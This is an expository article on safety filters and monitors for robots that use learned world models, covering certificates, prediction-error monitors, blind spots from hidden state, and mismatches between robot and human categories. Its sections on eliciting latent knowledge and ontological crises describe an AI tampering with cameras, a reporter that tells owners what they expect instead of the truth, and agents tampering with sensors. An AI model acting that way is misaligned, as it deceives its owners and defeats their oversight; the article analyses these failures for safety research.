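The first filter met its 2% error target even though the world model's state retained almost no information about the block. This was possible because walls caused most of the hazards, and the ball's position is enough to avoid those. The filter still accepted about one in seven of the hazards that the block caused. A calibrated error rate is an average over the hazards in the data, so it can be low even when the filter accepts a rarer kind of hazard much more often.

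The researchers also built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, so that the same action was safe in one and hazardous in the other. The filter on the world model's state never distinguished them, rejecting the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepting it in both scenes of the other 116. The filter on the separate encoder was correct in 86% of pairs. With that filter, the planner reached 72% of its reachable goals, as many as with no filter, compared with 39% with the filter on the world model's state. However, more of its episodes ended with the ball touching a wall.

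A second encoder is a promising fix when the camera records the danger, but it wouldn't have helped with the wax because it would have received the same colour images. The evidence comes from only one environment and one world model. The calibration used random actions, and Mootz and colleagues have not yet extended the 2% bound to actions that a planner proposes.

A filter can also adjust its caution while the robot is working. The filter in *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) does this using the gap between predicted and encoded states. When recent errors are larger, it considers a wider range of states around the next prediction and acts on the worst of them. When a simulated car hit a slippery patch that made it 1.5 times as fast as in training, the error rose sharply and the filter steered the car away from an obstacle. Another filter used disagreement among several predictors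 as its warning signal, but the disagreement barely changed because all the predictors were wrong in the same way.

In a simulated test with a robot arm where the researchers added mismatches between the model and the world, this caution reduced failures but left more episodes incomplete, partly because the ordinary policy had never learned to resume after an intervention. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) also found that planning for the worst case in the learned state improved safety when a robot could observe only part of its situation. Neither method reliably restores a missing variable. If temperature affects neither the predicted state nor the encoded one, the two states can match while the wax overheats, and the worst state in the range won't be a hotter one.

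### Dangers that nobody listed

The mutual-information diagnostic needs a label Y for every frame, so someone must first identify the danger. For the wax, Kim and colleagues decided that overheating was the failure, chose the temperature at which it began, and had an infrared camera to detect it. Their score of 0.801 for that camera gives no information about a loose pan handle. An auditor could compute a second score for the handle, but only after thinking of that danger and collecting examples of loose handles. Someone must also identify the danger before calibrating, which requires recorded failures, or choosing an extra sensor for training.

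Kim and colleagues acknowledge that identifying what a state lacks is harder outside controlled experiments like theirs. Homes are a likely place for this problem. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) lists three ways protection can fail, one of which is that a robot misses a relevant property of an object and so encodes the wrong safety constraint.

Some filters don't need the full list in advance. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user add a constraint while the robot is running, by supplying an image of the situation to avoid. The user still has to recognise the danger. A colour photograph of overheated wax that hasn't visibly melted would also match wax at a safe temperature.

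Another approach is to treat anything unfamiliar as unsafe. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, warn that ordinary latent filters may confidently classify risky, unfamiliar situations as safe. Their filter detects unfamiliar situations by measuring disagreement among predictors, so it needs no list of hazards. In Cao and Bansal's simulated arm test, it had the fewest failures under the added mismatches but often stopped the robot from finishing. It also helps little when the danger looks ordinary. A pan about to overheat can look just like the hundreds of safe pans in the training data, in which case nothing would make the predictors disagree.

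## Can a check on the learned state detect what the encoder left out?

A check on the learned state can't detect a missing quantity that never affects that state. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) constructs a small system in which the robot becomes increasingly unsafe while every signal computed from its learned state stays the same. It then works out when a safety guarantee on the learned state carries over to the physical robot.

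### What counts as a certificate

As before, r(x) is the learned state for a physical situation x. Let M(x) be the true safety margin, which is positive when the situation is safe, zero at the edge of failure and negative beyond it. A robot that sees only r(x) can't calculate M(x), so its filter uses some function C of the learned state instead. C is a *certificate* if

C(r(x)) ≤ M(x) for every situation x that the robot can reach

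A certificate may understate safety but never overstates it, so the robot is safe whenever C is zero or more.

C has one value for a whole fibre, because all the situations in it share a learned state. That value can't exceed the margin of the most dangerous situation in the fibre. If a fibre contains situations with margins of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, C can be at most 0.2. If it also contains one with a margin of −0.3, C has to be negative for all four.

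### Two runs with the same learned state

The counterexample has two physical quantities, x₁ and x₂, and the encoder keeps only x₁. With convenient numbers, the rules are

rate of change of x₁ = u
rate of change of x₂ = x₂
M = 1 − x₁ − x₂

where u is the robot's action. The policy chooses u = 0, so if x₁ starts at 0 it stays there. If x₂ also starts at 0, nothing ever changes and the margin stays at 1. But if x₂ starts at 0.01, it grows as 0.01eᵗ.

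| Time (seconds) | Hidden x₂ | True margin | Learned state | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 4.61 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 4.03 | −3.03 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 29.81 | −28.81 | 0 | 0 |

The world model correctly predicts that x₁ changes only through u, so its error is always zero. No certificate can exist, because its value at the learned state 0 would have to be at most −3.03, at most −28.81, and so on without a lower limit.

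A monitor that records every past learned state and action also fails, because the safe run and the dangerous run produce the same states and actions at every moment. Anything the monitor computes from them is therefore the same for both runs.

Mootz and colleagues found the same failure in CartPole with an encoder that kept only the pole's angle and angular velocity. To be safe, the cart had to stay on a track that extended two metres to either side of the centre. They started two runs with the same pole angle. In one, the cart was at rest in the centre, and in the other it was 1.5 metres to one side and moving outwards at 0.5 metres per second. The learned states and prediction errors were identical throughout the two runs, but one cart left the track after 9.0 seconds and the other left at the opposite end after 1.8 seconds.

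### What each condition contributes

Three properties of x₂ together rule out a certificate. It is hidden, meaning it never influences the learned state. It is unstable, so small values grow. And the safety margin falls without bound as x₂ rises.

Suppose x₂ is no longer hidden and slightly affects x₁, which now changes at a rate of u + 0.1x₂. A monitor that tracks how fast the learned state changes can then recover x₂ by subtracting u from that rate and multiplying by 10. This also multiplies any noise by 10, so an error of 0.01 in the measured rate becomes an error of 0.1 in x₂. The weaker the influence of x₂, the more the noise is amplified, and Mootz and colleagues leave open how well recovery works as the influence approaches zero.

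If x₂ shrinks instead of growing, it never exceeds its starting value of 0.01. A certificate can then subtract 0.01 and give 0.99. But stability alone doesn't guarantee a useful certificate. In one of the paper's simulations, x₁ stayed at 0.5 and pushed x₂ up while x₂ decayed at rate a, so x₂ settled at 0.5/a. The margin was 0.5 − 0.5x₂, and the filter's own function always gave 0.5. With a = 0.8, the true margin never fell below 0.1. With a = 0.25, x₂ would approach 2 and the margin −0.5. A certificate still exists in that case, but it would have to be negative, so it could never show that the robot is safe.

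The last property no longer holds if the harm from x₂ levels off as x₂ grows. For example, if the margin is 1 − x₁ − 0.5 tanh(x₂), x₂ can reduce it by at most 0.5, because tanh never exceeds 1. The function C = 0.5 − x₁ is then a certificate, even though x₂ remains hidden and unstable.

Few physical quantities grow without limit. A hot plate, for example, has a maximum temperature, and a track has an end. So for most robots, the practical problem is a certificate that is negative almost everywhere, which is little better than having none. The result about monitors holds even when quantities are bounded, because it requires only that a safe run and an unsafe run produce the same learned states and actions.

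### The fibre defect and the transfer bound

When the hidden part stays within limits, a guarantee can carry over with some deductions. The designer picks one reference situation x_s in each fibre and makes sure that C(s) is no higher than the true margin there. The *fibre defect* measures how much worse the rest of the fibre can be:

D(s) = the largest value of M(x_s) − M(x) over the reachable situations x in the fibre of s

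If three situations have margins of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and the one with 0.5 is the reference, the defect is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The situation with a margin of 0.9 doesn't affect the defect because it is safer than the reference.

The *transfer bound* then limits how unsafe the robot can become if it starts with C no lower than −Lγ/α:

M(x) ≥ C(s) − D(s) ≥ −(Lγ/α + D̄)

Here γ is the largest gap between the learned state's actual rate of change and the rate the model predicts. L is how steeply C changes with the learned state, so the model's error can lower C at a rate of at most Lγ. The filter requires that, according to the model, C never fall faster than α times its current value, which slows its fall as it approaches zero. Allowing for the model's error, the true rate of change of C is at least −αC − Lγ. When C reaches −Lγ/α, this bound is zero, so C can't fall any further. D̄ is the largest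 defect of any fibre the robot can reach.

With L = 0.5, γ = 0.4 and α = 4, the model's error can lower C by 0.05. If D̄ is 0.3, the true margin could be as low as −0.35, which is a failure. The designer can fix this by making the filter keep C above 0.35 instead of 0. The model's error may then lower C to 0.30, which is just enough to cover the worst situation in the fibre. This only works if the robot has actions that can hold C at the higher level, which the designer has to check again.

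The deduction for model error comes from Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*. They handled fibres by certifying only learned states that no unsafe situation can produce. In the counterexample, every learned state can come from an unsafe situation, so none can be certified. Their theorem still holds, but checking only that γ is zero misses its other condition.

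### Detectability

Whether the defect is finite depends on *detectability*, a concept from control theory. A system is detectable if any quantity that can't be inferred from its outputs decays to zero by itself. Mootz and colleagues need only a weaker version, in which these quantities may grow as long as safety doesn't depend on them.

Suppose the encoder omits two quantities: p, which shrinks over time, and q, which grows as eᵗ. A margin of 1 − 2p passes the test, but a margin of 1 − 2p − 0.001q fails despite q's small weight. If q starts at 0.01 and p is negligible, the margin reaches zero after about 11.5 seconds.

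In a linear system, every rate of change is a weighted sum of the state and the action. For these systems, if the margin passes, every function C that meets the conditions of the transfer bound carries over with a finite deduction. If it fails, no continuous certificate exists. The proof requires that the part the encoder can reveal stays bounded, and it excludes hidden quantities that neither grow nor shrink by themselves, such as the cart in the pole-only example, which the researchers analysed separately. A better policy can't change the result, because two situations with the same learned states always get the same actions, so the difference between them evolves as if the robot were uncontrolled.

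An auditor could run this test before anyone trains a policy or a filter. But it requires the equations of the physical system, which people often lack when a robot learns from camera images.

Ordinary training doesn't rule out an encoder that fails the test. In *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) study models that predict the next learned state without reconstructing images. They prove that for some linear systems, an encoder can omit every growing quantity and still reach the lowest possible training error. Such an encoder keeps only the shrinking quantities, which the model can predict perfectly, and spreads their values out enough to satisfy the loss term that prevents collapse.

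In simulated CartPole, a standard linear feedback controller designed from such a model succeeded in none of ten trials. When training required the network to reconstruct the robot's actions from the first and last learned states, the controller succeeded in all ten. Two other planners, which search over sequences of actions, succeeded in 90% to 100% of trials with models trained without this requirement. Those encoders must have kept a lot of information about the pole, so although the theorem shows that training permits an encoder to leave such information out, it doesn't show that this usually happens.

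Reconstructing actions also preserves only information about what the actions can influence. In their maze experiment on needless caution, Mootz and colleagues used a world model trained this way, and its state still left out the block. This may be because the block was a fixed piece of wall that no push on the ball could move.

### What the CartPole encoders showed

To test whether these quantities are informative in practice, Mootz and colleagues trained 60 encoders to compress the four numbers of the CartPole state into two. Half were trained to predict the motion of the learned state and to imitate an expert controller. The other half were also trained to make the cart's position readable by a linear probe. The margin was 1 − |p|/2, where p is the cart's position in metres.

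| | Plain encoders | Encoders with position readout |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the cart on the track | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Typical error in reading the position | 13.9 cm | 0.6 cm |
| Average model error (estimate of γ) | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Median estimated fibre defect | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Bound leaves some states it could certify | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

Behaviour hardly differed between the two groups, and average model error was slightly higher for the encoders that kept the position. The estimated fibre defect separated the groups with no overlap.

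The probe's error for the plain encoders averaged 14 centimetres on a four-metre track, but some positions were confused by much more. Some pairs of situations had nearly the same learned state even though the cart was near the centre in one and about 1.5 metres from it in the other. With the one plain encoder that failed, the cart reached the end of the track while the filter's function still gave a margin of 0.26.

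The counts in the last row depend on α, which the researchers set to 4. Only 3 of the 30 readout encoders left anything to certify when α was 1, but all 30 did when it was 8. The plain encoders never left anything to certify, but the calculation may be too strict on them because it subtracts the defect from a function that the researchers had already lowered to fit the recorded situations.

These numbers don't certify an encoder, because they are estimated from recorded runs, and the recordings may lack a more dangerous situation in the same fibre. The encoders took the true physical state as input, and estimating the defect also required it. Mootz and colleagues didn't build a filter from any of these encoders, and they leave open how to extend the theory to encoders with memory or discrete codes, which many image-based world models use.

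### Monitors based on prediction error

According to the survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), runtime verifiers compare predicted and observed transitions while the robot is working. The filter that Cao and Bansal tested on a slippery patch is an elaborate version that acts on the most dangerous learned state within a certain radius of the next prediction.

The filter adjusts the radius so that about 20% of the prediction errors exceed it. With the researchers' settings, each error outside the radius lowers the filter's tolerance by 0.04 and each error inside raises it by 0.01, so the changes balance when one error in five falls outside. A lower tolerance means a larger radius, up to a limit taken from earlier runs. At the start, when the filter has few errors to use, it sets the radius to this limit.

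Such a check can detect when the world moves differently from the model, or when observations no longer match the model's predictions. In a hardware test, a robot arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed recorded movements with their own filter and with each of three others. When they jerked the tomato out of the pan, their filter still prevented many of the failures, while two of the others prevented very few. When the model received images that were ten steps old, about two thirds of a second, their filter rescued twice as many runs as the best of the others.

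Some of those filters rely on signals that can miss such errors. ACoFi, for example, checks whether its safety estimate agrees with the estimate for the next moment. In the slippery-car test, both estimates came from the same mistaken model, so they agreed, and the warning score stayed at zero for several steps after the car had sped up. Comparing predictions with observations avoids this problem.

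In the counterexample, however, every error is zero. Cao and Bansal's filter would start cautiously but then shrink its radius to zero, so it would be least cautious while x₂ was growing. As with the wax, a larger radius wouldn't reveal the missing quantity.

A theorem for the filter bounds how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but not how often the robot fails. For a hardware run of 150 steps, it guarantees with at least 75% probability that no more than about 56% of the errors exceed the radius. The guarantee assumes that new runs resemble the earlier ones, which the filter's interventions may prevent. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the method reacts to errors after they appear and gives no formal guarantee of safety.

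A monitor can also learn from examples of failure. *FARM* (2026) trains a detector on the internal predictive states of a frozen world model. The detector may pick up signs of failure that prediction error misses, but it can't distinguish two situations that produce identical states. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a separate visual detector on successful and failed runs, then trains a second network to predict how a proposed action will change the risk. Such a detector could keep a visible difference that the robot's main encoder drops, if the training runs include failures caused by that difference.

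Detecting a failure is also not enough to prevent it. In the wax example, the filter took over in time but left the pan on the hot plate. *Towards Safe World Models* calls detection without a timely and available response "diagnostic evidence, not protection evidence". It recommends testing monitors with delayed alerts, faulty sensors and missing backup controllers, and reporting unnecessary interventions as well as misses.

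### How much caution a merged state forces on a filter

The overlap from the maze experiment measures this caution as the share of safe actions that lie in the same cell as a hazard. Mootz and colleagues use cells because the fibre defect requires the true state, and because two recorded images almost never produce exactly the same continuous numbers. The defect also couldn't rank encoders using only safe and unsafe labels, because a single fibre containing both would raise it to its maximum of 1.

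In the maze with the block, a separate encoder trained on safety labels had a much lower overlap than the world model's own state, but adding the labels to the world model's training barely reduced the overlap. The next table repeats the comparison with different numbers of cells and different limits on the share of hazards the filter may accept. The last two rows show reference filters that read the simulator's true values.

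| What the filter reads | Overlap, 50 cells | Overlap, 200 cells | Safe actions refused, 0.2% of hazards allowed | 1% allowed | 20% allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model's state | 97–100% | 84–86% | 66.8% | 40.2% | 4.1% |
| World model trained with labels | 100% | 78–81% | 64.3% | 42.7% | 4.2% |
| Separate safety encoder | 52–54% | 37% | 28.0% | 20.5% | 4.4% |
| Ball's position and velocity only | not given | not given | 84.0% | 69.2% | 8.2% |
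| Full physical state | not given | not given | 60.0% | 37.7% | 5.0% |

(The cell counts refer to the learned state; the researchers also divided the actions into nine bins.)

The separate encoder has the lowest overlap at both resolutions, but overlap falls as the cells get smaller. If every recorded action had its own cell, the overlap would be zero for any encoder. The measure is therefore useful for comparing encoders at the same resolution, but a single value means little by itself.

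The overlap also doesn't limit how well a trained filter can perform, because a classifier can make different decisions within a cell. Even at the strictest setting, the filter on the world model's state refused only about two thirds of safe actions, although its overlap was above 80%. The full physical state contains everything needed to avoid the block, yet its filter refused more than twice as many safe actions as the separate encoder's. Refusals therefore depend on both whether the state contains the information and how well the classifier has learned to use it. When the filters were allowed to accept a fifth of all hazards, the three designs performed about equally well.

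Distances between learned states show more directly what each encoder lost. When two scenes differed only in the block's position, the typical distance between their states in the world model was about 0.001% of the distance between unrelated scenes. Training with labels raised this to 1.1%, compared with 88% for the separate encoder. The results for the first two designs come from one training run each, so another run, or a greater weight on the labels, might have retained more information about the block.

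## What if the robot's categories do not match people's words?

The safety filters in the maze experiment learned from labelled examples of hazards, but people at home give orders in words, such as "put the mugs in the dishwasher" or "never leave a knife near the baby's chair". A robot can obey only if something connects each word to the robot's learned state. In the simplest design, the connection is a function w that takes the learned state s and returns true when the word applies. A planner looks for actions that will make "mug in the dishwasher" true and rejects any that would make "knife near the baby's chair" true. Because w is a probe that the robot acts on, errors in w become errors in behaviour. If nobody specified the robot's categories, there may be no w that matches the word.

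### Four kinds of mismatch

The robot's learned state may not capture the distinction that a person's word makes. Suppose someone tells the robot to use only clean towels. If it learned about towels by folding them, and clean and dirty towels fold the same way, its learned state may be the same for both. Every possible w then gives the same answer for both, however carefully the person explains "clean". In that case, the robot needs a different encoder, and perhaps another sensor.

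It may also merge two human categories under one symbol. A robot that sorts objects by pushing and stacking them could give mugs and small flowerpots the same code, so if told to load the mugs into the dishwasher, it would load the flowerpots too. The rest of the learned state may still record a difference, such as their colour or where they usually stand. If it does, someone can train a better w without changing the encoder.

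A robot can also split a category that people treat as one. It might class knives that stand upright separately from knives that lie flat, because its gripper has to approach them differently. If the owner uses only knives that lie flat to teach the robot to keep knives away from the baby's chair, the robot may not apply the rule to a knife standing in a jar. Somebody has to know about the split before they can fix the problem by merging the two categories.

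Finally, the robot may track a proxy, something that usually coincides with what the person means. For example, someone tells a robot vacuum cleaner not to run while the baby is asleep, and it learns to stay off whenever the nursery is dark. Suppose that in 1,000 hours the baby is asleep in the dark nursery for 290, asleep in the living room with the nursery light on for 10, and awake with the nursery light on for 700. "The nursery is dark" agrees with "the baby is asleep" in 99% of those hours, but the robot could still run during all 10 hours when the baby is asleep in the living room.

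A cross-tabulation of human labels against the robot's codes shows where the robot has merged or split people's categories. A probe that predicts a label no better than guessing suggests that the robot's representation lacks that distinction. If the robot has learned a good proxy for what a word means, both checks will miss the mismatch unless someone tests the robot in the few situations where the proxy and the meaning differ.

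### Comparing a robot's representation with a person's

In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) define a score for how well the two match. They assume that a person who judges how a robot carries a coffee mug attends to a few quantities, such as the mug's tilt and its distance from a laptop. Let φ_H(o_H) be the list of these quantities, computed from what the person observes, and let φ_R(o_R) be the robot's learned state. Their *representation alignment* is

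ψ = −min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R(o_R) − φ_H(o_H)‖² − λ dim(φ_R)

where the sum runs over situations, F is a linear transformation, dim counts the numbers in the robot's state, and λ is a weight that the designer chooses. The first term is the error of the best linear probe for the person's quantities. The second penalises a large state, because irrelevant numbers give the robot more chances to learn a coincidence.

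Suppose the person cares about tilt and distance. A robot that stores their sum and difference has no probe error and scores −2λ. One that also stores eight numbers about the tablecloth scores −10λ. A third robot stores only the distance and scores −E − λ, where E is the total error that remains in the tilt. If E is smaller than λ, the third robot scores best. E will be small when mugs hardly ever tilt in the recorded situations, so the formula can favour a state that leaves out information about a rare danger. A designer could prevent this by giving more weight to situations where mistakes do more harm.

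The formula is hard to apply because nobody can observe φ_H directly, and Bobu, Peng and colleagues say they don't offer a practical way to solve it. They reviewed over 100 papers on robot learning and found few that had measured alignment. In one of these, a representation trained with human supervision matched people's up to 60% better than the raw observations did. In another, features that people taught the robot one at a time cut the error to a third, but the advantage disappeared when the robot learned the features poorly. Bobu, Peng and colleagues conclude that closer alignment always requires more human effort, and that it is "unreasonable to assume that robot and human representations will naturally align".

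### Explaining a correction by the wrong feature

An auditor can find a mismatch by watching how the robot responds when a person corrects it. A robot arm plans the path with the lowest weighted sum of features, such as height above the table. If a person pushes the arm onto another path, the robot compares the features of the two paths and changes the weights in favour of the person's path. This works only if the robot has a feature for whatever the person was trying to change.

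Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a test for this that Bobu and others had developed earlier. Let u be the person's push, and let u* be the smallest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount. The robot's confidence that it has understood the correction is

β = k / (2c(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

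where k is the number of dimensions of the push and c expresses how much people dislike effort. People presumably push no harder than they need to. If the push was much stronger than the robot's features require, some of it was probably meant for something the robot doesn't represent. With k = 7, c = 1 and ‖u‖² = 25, the confidence is 3.5 if the smallest sufficient push has a squared size of 24, and about 0.17 if it has a squared size of 4.

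The test can fail badly. Suppose a robot arm is carrying coffee close to a laptop, and the only feature it represents is height above the table. Its owner wants more distance from the laptop and lifts the arm straight up. The smallest push that produces the same change in height is that same lift, so the difference in the formula is zero and the confidence has no upper limit. The robot learns a preference for carrying cups high, and may later carry them high over the laptop.

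Bobu and Peng (2022), in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, use the term *feature confusion* for cases where a person's correction refers to something the robot doesn't represent, but the robot can explain the correction anyway and so detects no error. They expect this especially when the representation is highly expressive. This is a concern for learned states with dozens or thousands of numbers, because almost any push will change some combination of them. They suggest more varied human input, since a wrong explanation may fit one correction but is unlikely to fit all of them. For example, if the owner next pushes the arm sideways, the height doesn't change, so u* is zero and the confidence falls to 0.14.

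Low confidence is also ambiguous, because it could mean either that the robot lacks a feature or that an inexperienced person pushed the robot clumsily. Bobu and Peng note that more data would average out the clumsiness, but a robot that has to respond during the task may have only a few corrections.

A third possibility is that the robot has learned the right feature too narrowly, which Lourenço and colleagues try to detect. Their simulated arm had learned two features, one around a laptop and one around a vase, but had no record of which object each depended on. They moved the laptop, and a person used a cursor to push the arm away from the laptop's new position. Both features were zero there, so neither could explain the push. The program then shifted the planned and corrected paths back to where the laptop used to be. There, the correction lowered one feature from 20.13 to 18.6 and left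 the other at zero. The program inferred that the first feature belonged to the laptop and moved it to the new position. If neither feature had explained the push even after the shift, the robot would have asked the person to teach it a new one.

This can also uncover a proxy. If a vase always stood on the laptop during training, the robot could not have known which of the two to avoid. A correction given after someone separates them would help settle it. However, the evidence is a worked demonstration with two objects and no success rates. The method assumes that each correction concerns one feature, and someone has to set the threshold between low and high confidence by hand. The diagnosis also starts only when confidence is low, so it can't catch feature confusion.

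### When the robot replaces its model

A word that matches the robot's learned state today may stop matching it after retraining, which can change what a code stands for.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes the general problem. An agent's *ontology* is the set of states and objects in its model of the world, and its designers may define its goal in those terms. If the agent adopts a better model, the goal may no longer have a clear meaning, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, where its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, it has to work out what its goal now refers to.

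De Blanc proposes translating each new state into the old model and applying the old goal there. If U gives the value of each old state and f maps new states to old ones, the value of a new state x is U(f(x)). To find f, a program also looks for a map from old states to new ones. It adjusts both maps so that translating a state into the other model, predicting the result of an action there and translating that result back gives nearly the same prediction as not translating at all. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings.

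He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The best result from ten runs of the search mapped each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, so the agent still went to the right end. The new middle position mapped to the old second and third positions with a probability of about one half each.

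That half matters for prohibitions. If the owner had banned the third of the four positions, the translation would fully forbid the fourth of the five and half forbid the middle one. The agent can't half enter a position, so someone has to decide whether the ban applies to the middle one. A cautious designer would apply it, but many such decisions could leave the robot with little room to move.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models. The method also assumes that the sensors and actions stay the same, although a household robot may get a new camera or gripper. Defining goals in terms of sensor readings would avoid translation, because the readings mean the same thing under both models. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the outside world, and an agent judged by its sensor readings may tamper with them.

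### Translating the robot's knowledge or predicting the person's

Suppose an owner asks a robot whether the gas is off. The robot has turned the knob to "off", but its learned state, which draws on the force measured at its wrist, records that the knob slipped and the valve didn't move. A reporter, a network trained to answer questions from the learned state, could translate what the state contains and answer no, or it could predict what a person looking at the camera image would believe and answer yes.

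*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, calls the two reporters the direct translator and the human simulator. In the report's example, an AI system guards a diamond by choosing action sequences whose predicted camera images look good to people. Some of those sequences might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict what the camera would show, the system would have to account for the tampering in some way. The problem is to train a reporter that passes this information on.

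The obvious method is to train the reporter on situations that people understand fully, but this does not ensure that it answers correctly in harder ones. When people understand a situation fully, what they believe about it is true, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same training error. If people label some examples wrongly, training favours the human simulator, which reproduces their mistakes. An auditor can have the same problem when training a probe for "gas off" on labels that people gave from camera images, if all the knobs in the training data worked.

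Later proposals were meant to make the human simulator harder to learn. One would reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since a reporter that looks only at the video should ignore that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the video, then answer as if that world were real, so its answers would vary with the state without translating it.

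An extra sensor can distinguish the two reporters in a kitchen. If the training data include cases where a knob slips and a gas meter provides the labels, the human simulator gives wrong answers and training can reject it. Christiano and colleagues agree that independent sensors are sensible, but they want a method that works even when a very capable system makes plans that defeat every sensor. They deliberately look for possible failures, and they say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find. Their argument shows that correct answers on easy questions aren't enough evidence to trust a reporter, but it doesn't show how often a robot's reporter would mislead its owner.

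It also applies only if the learned state contains the information. In the wax experiment, the camera-only model's learned state contained little information about how hot the wax was, so a direct translator could have reported little about its temperature.

### Do useful categories converge?

These arguments would matter less if machines tended to form the same categories as people. Wentworth, an independent researcher who works on a mathematical account of abstraction, proposes that they do. In his account, an abstraction summarises the information about one part of the world that is relevant far away from it. To someone across the room, a mug's position and contents matter, but the arrangement of its atoms doesn't. His *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that most human concepts work like this and that a wide range of minds and machines converge on roughly the same ones. He argues that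 science would not work as it does unless such short summaries existed fairly often.

*Natural Abstractions*, a summary and critique of John Wentworth's work, separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from a specific mathematical description of those abstractions. Theorems about that description would not show that a given robot has learned the same categories as its owner, so that has to be tested by experiment.

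Some results on robots and physical systems fit the hypothesis. Griffith and colleagues' humanoid robot sorted containers almost exactly as people do, and Chen and colleagues' pendulum networks produced the same number of variables from one training run to the next. But the variables themselves differed between runs, and Jin and colleagues' retrained autoencoders shared few of their top features. If two copies of one system differ this much, people have little reason to expect any single feature to match a word. The hypothesis could still be right about the information the variables carry together, since the same information can be split into variables in many ways.

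Another objection is that the usefulness of a summary depends on who uses it. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay against the hypothesis, acknowledges overlap with an earlier post calling abstractions observer-dependent. In the robot experiments, the categories did change with the actions and senses available. A person learns early to separate hot pans from cold ones because hot pans burn, but a robot with a metal gripper has no such reason unless somebody builds one into its training.

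*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* takes a position in between. It compares categories to the bodies of sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs, which evolved similar shapes from very different ancestors. Similar pressures can produce similar abstractions, but the similarity may not survive a change in the network's design or training. This seems the safest view for an auditor, because categories that look alike can still differ in ways that matter. A dolphin is shaped like a shark but has to surface to breathe, so it would drown if someone kept it under water like a shark. Similarly, a robot's "cup" category may match the human one for every cup on the shelves of a house and differ only for a cup that has just come out of the microwave.

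### Asking people which movements are alike

If the robot's categories don't come to match people's on their own, people can try to teach the robot theirs. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) do this in *SIRL* without asking people to name anything. They show a person three movements of a robot arm and ask which two are most alike. A person who cares about the laptop will pair two movements that stay away from it, even if they follow very different paths.

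Training then pulls the learned states of the two similar movements together and pushes the third away. If A and P are the similar pair and N is the odd one out, the error is

max( d(A, P) − d(A, N) + m, 0 )

where d is the squared distance between learned states and m is a margin. With m = 1, a pair at distance 1 and an odd one out at distance 4 give no error. If the odd one out is at distance 1.5, the error is 0.5, and training moves it further off. The method computes the error twice, with each of the similar movements in the role of A.

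In simulation, a program answered these questions using four known features, such as the distance to a laptop and whether the arm held a cup upright. The input for each arm movement had 2,037 numbers, and the learned state had six. After SIRL trained on 1,000 questions, a linear probe predicted the four features better from its state than from any alternative, including a network trained to reconstruct its input and networks trained on people's preferences between movements. With only 100 questions, SIRL was no better than an untrained network at learning new preferences for the arm. The networks trained on preferences often did worse than the untrained network, apparently because they had picked up coincidences in the training data.

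Ten people then answered 100 questions each about an arm moving near a table and a laptop. The resulting state predicted the two relevant features about twice as well as an untrained network did. It also helped the robot learn each person's preferences, including those of people whose answers were not used in training. These gains in predicting preferences were much smaller than in the simulations but still statistically significant (p = 0.025, and 0.043 for the held-out people).

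The study probably makes the task look easier than it would be in a home. The experimenters told the participants in advance that the features of interest were the distances to the table and the laptop, and Bobu, Liu and colleagues admit that they almost "engineered" the participants' representation. Most participants also had a technical background. Even so, some participants struggled when both features changed at once, and some judged the same movements differently from another viewpoint.

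The method addresses merged and split categories fairly directly, since people's answers show what belongs together. But it can't supply a distinction that the display doesn't show. If nobody can see from the animation that a cup is hot, the robot will learn from their answers to treat hot and cold cups alike. The robot could also learn a proxy for what people had in mind, because a person who pairs two movements doesn't explain why.

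### Showing the robot what to avoid

*AnySafe* lets an owner show the robot a picture of a danger instead of describing it in words. The world model encodes the picture, and the safety filter keeps the robot away from any learned state that is too similar to that encoding. The filter is trained using random images from the recorded data as forbidden situations, so the owner doesn't have to specify the real one in advance.

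The filter's performance then depends on how similarity is measured. Comparing the world model's states directly worked poorly for a simulated vehicle that had to stay away from a place shown in an image. The filter's balanced accuracy at telling safe situations from unsafe ones was only 0.755, and the reported error rates imply that it accepted about 48% of the unsafe ones. Training a small extra network, called a projector, to make similarity follow the distance between the vehicle's positions raised balanced accuracy to 0.942 and cut the share of unsafe situations accepted to about 8%. A filter built for one fixed constraint reached 0.965, so the flexible filter lost little accuracy.

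When a real Franka arm swept sweets across a table, the AnySafe filter kept them out of whatever region the user's picture showed, with violations below 2%. Three filters trained for fixed regions could not do this for arbitrary pictures. When the researchers chose a place between two of those regions, AnySafe classified it as unsafe, but none of the fixed filters did.

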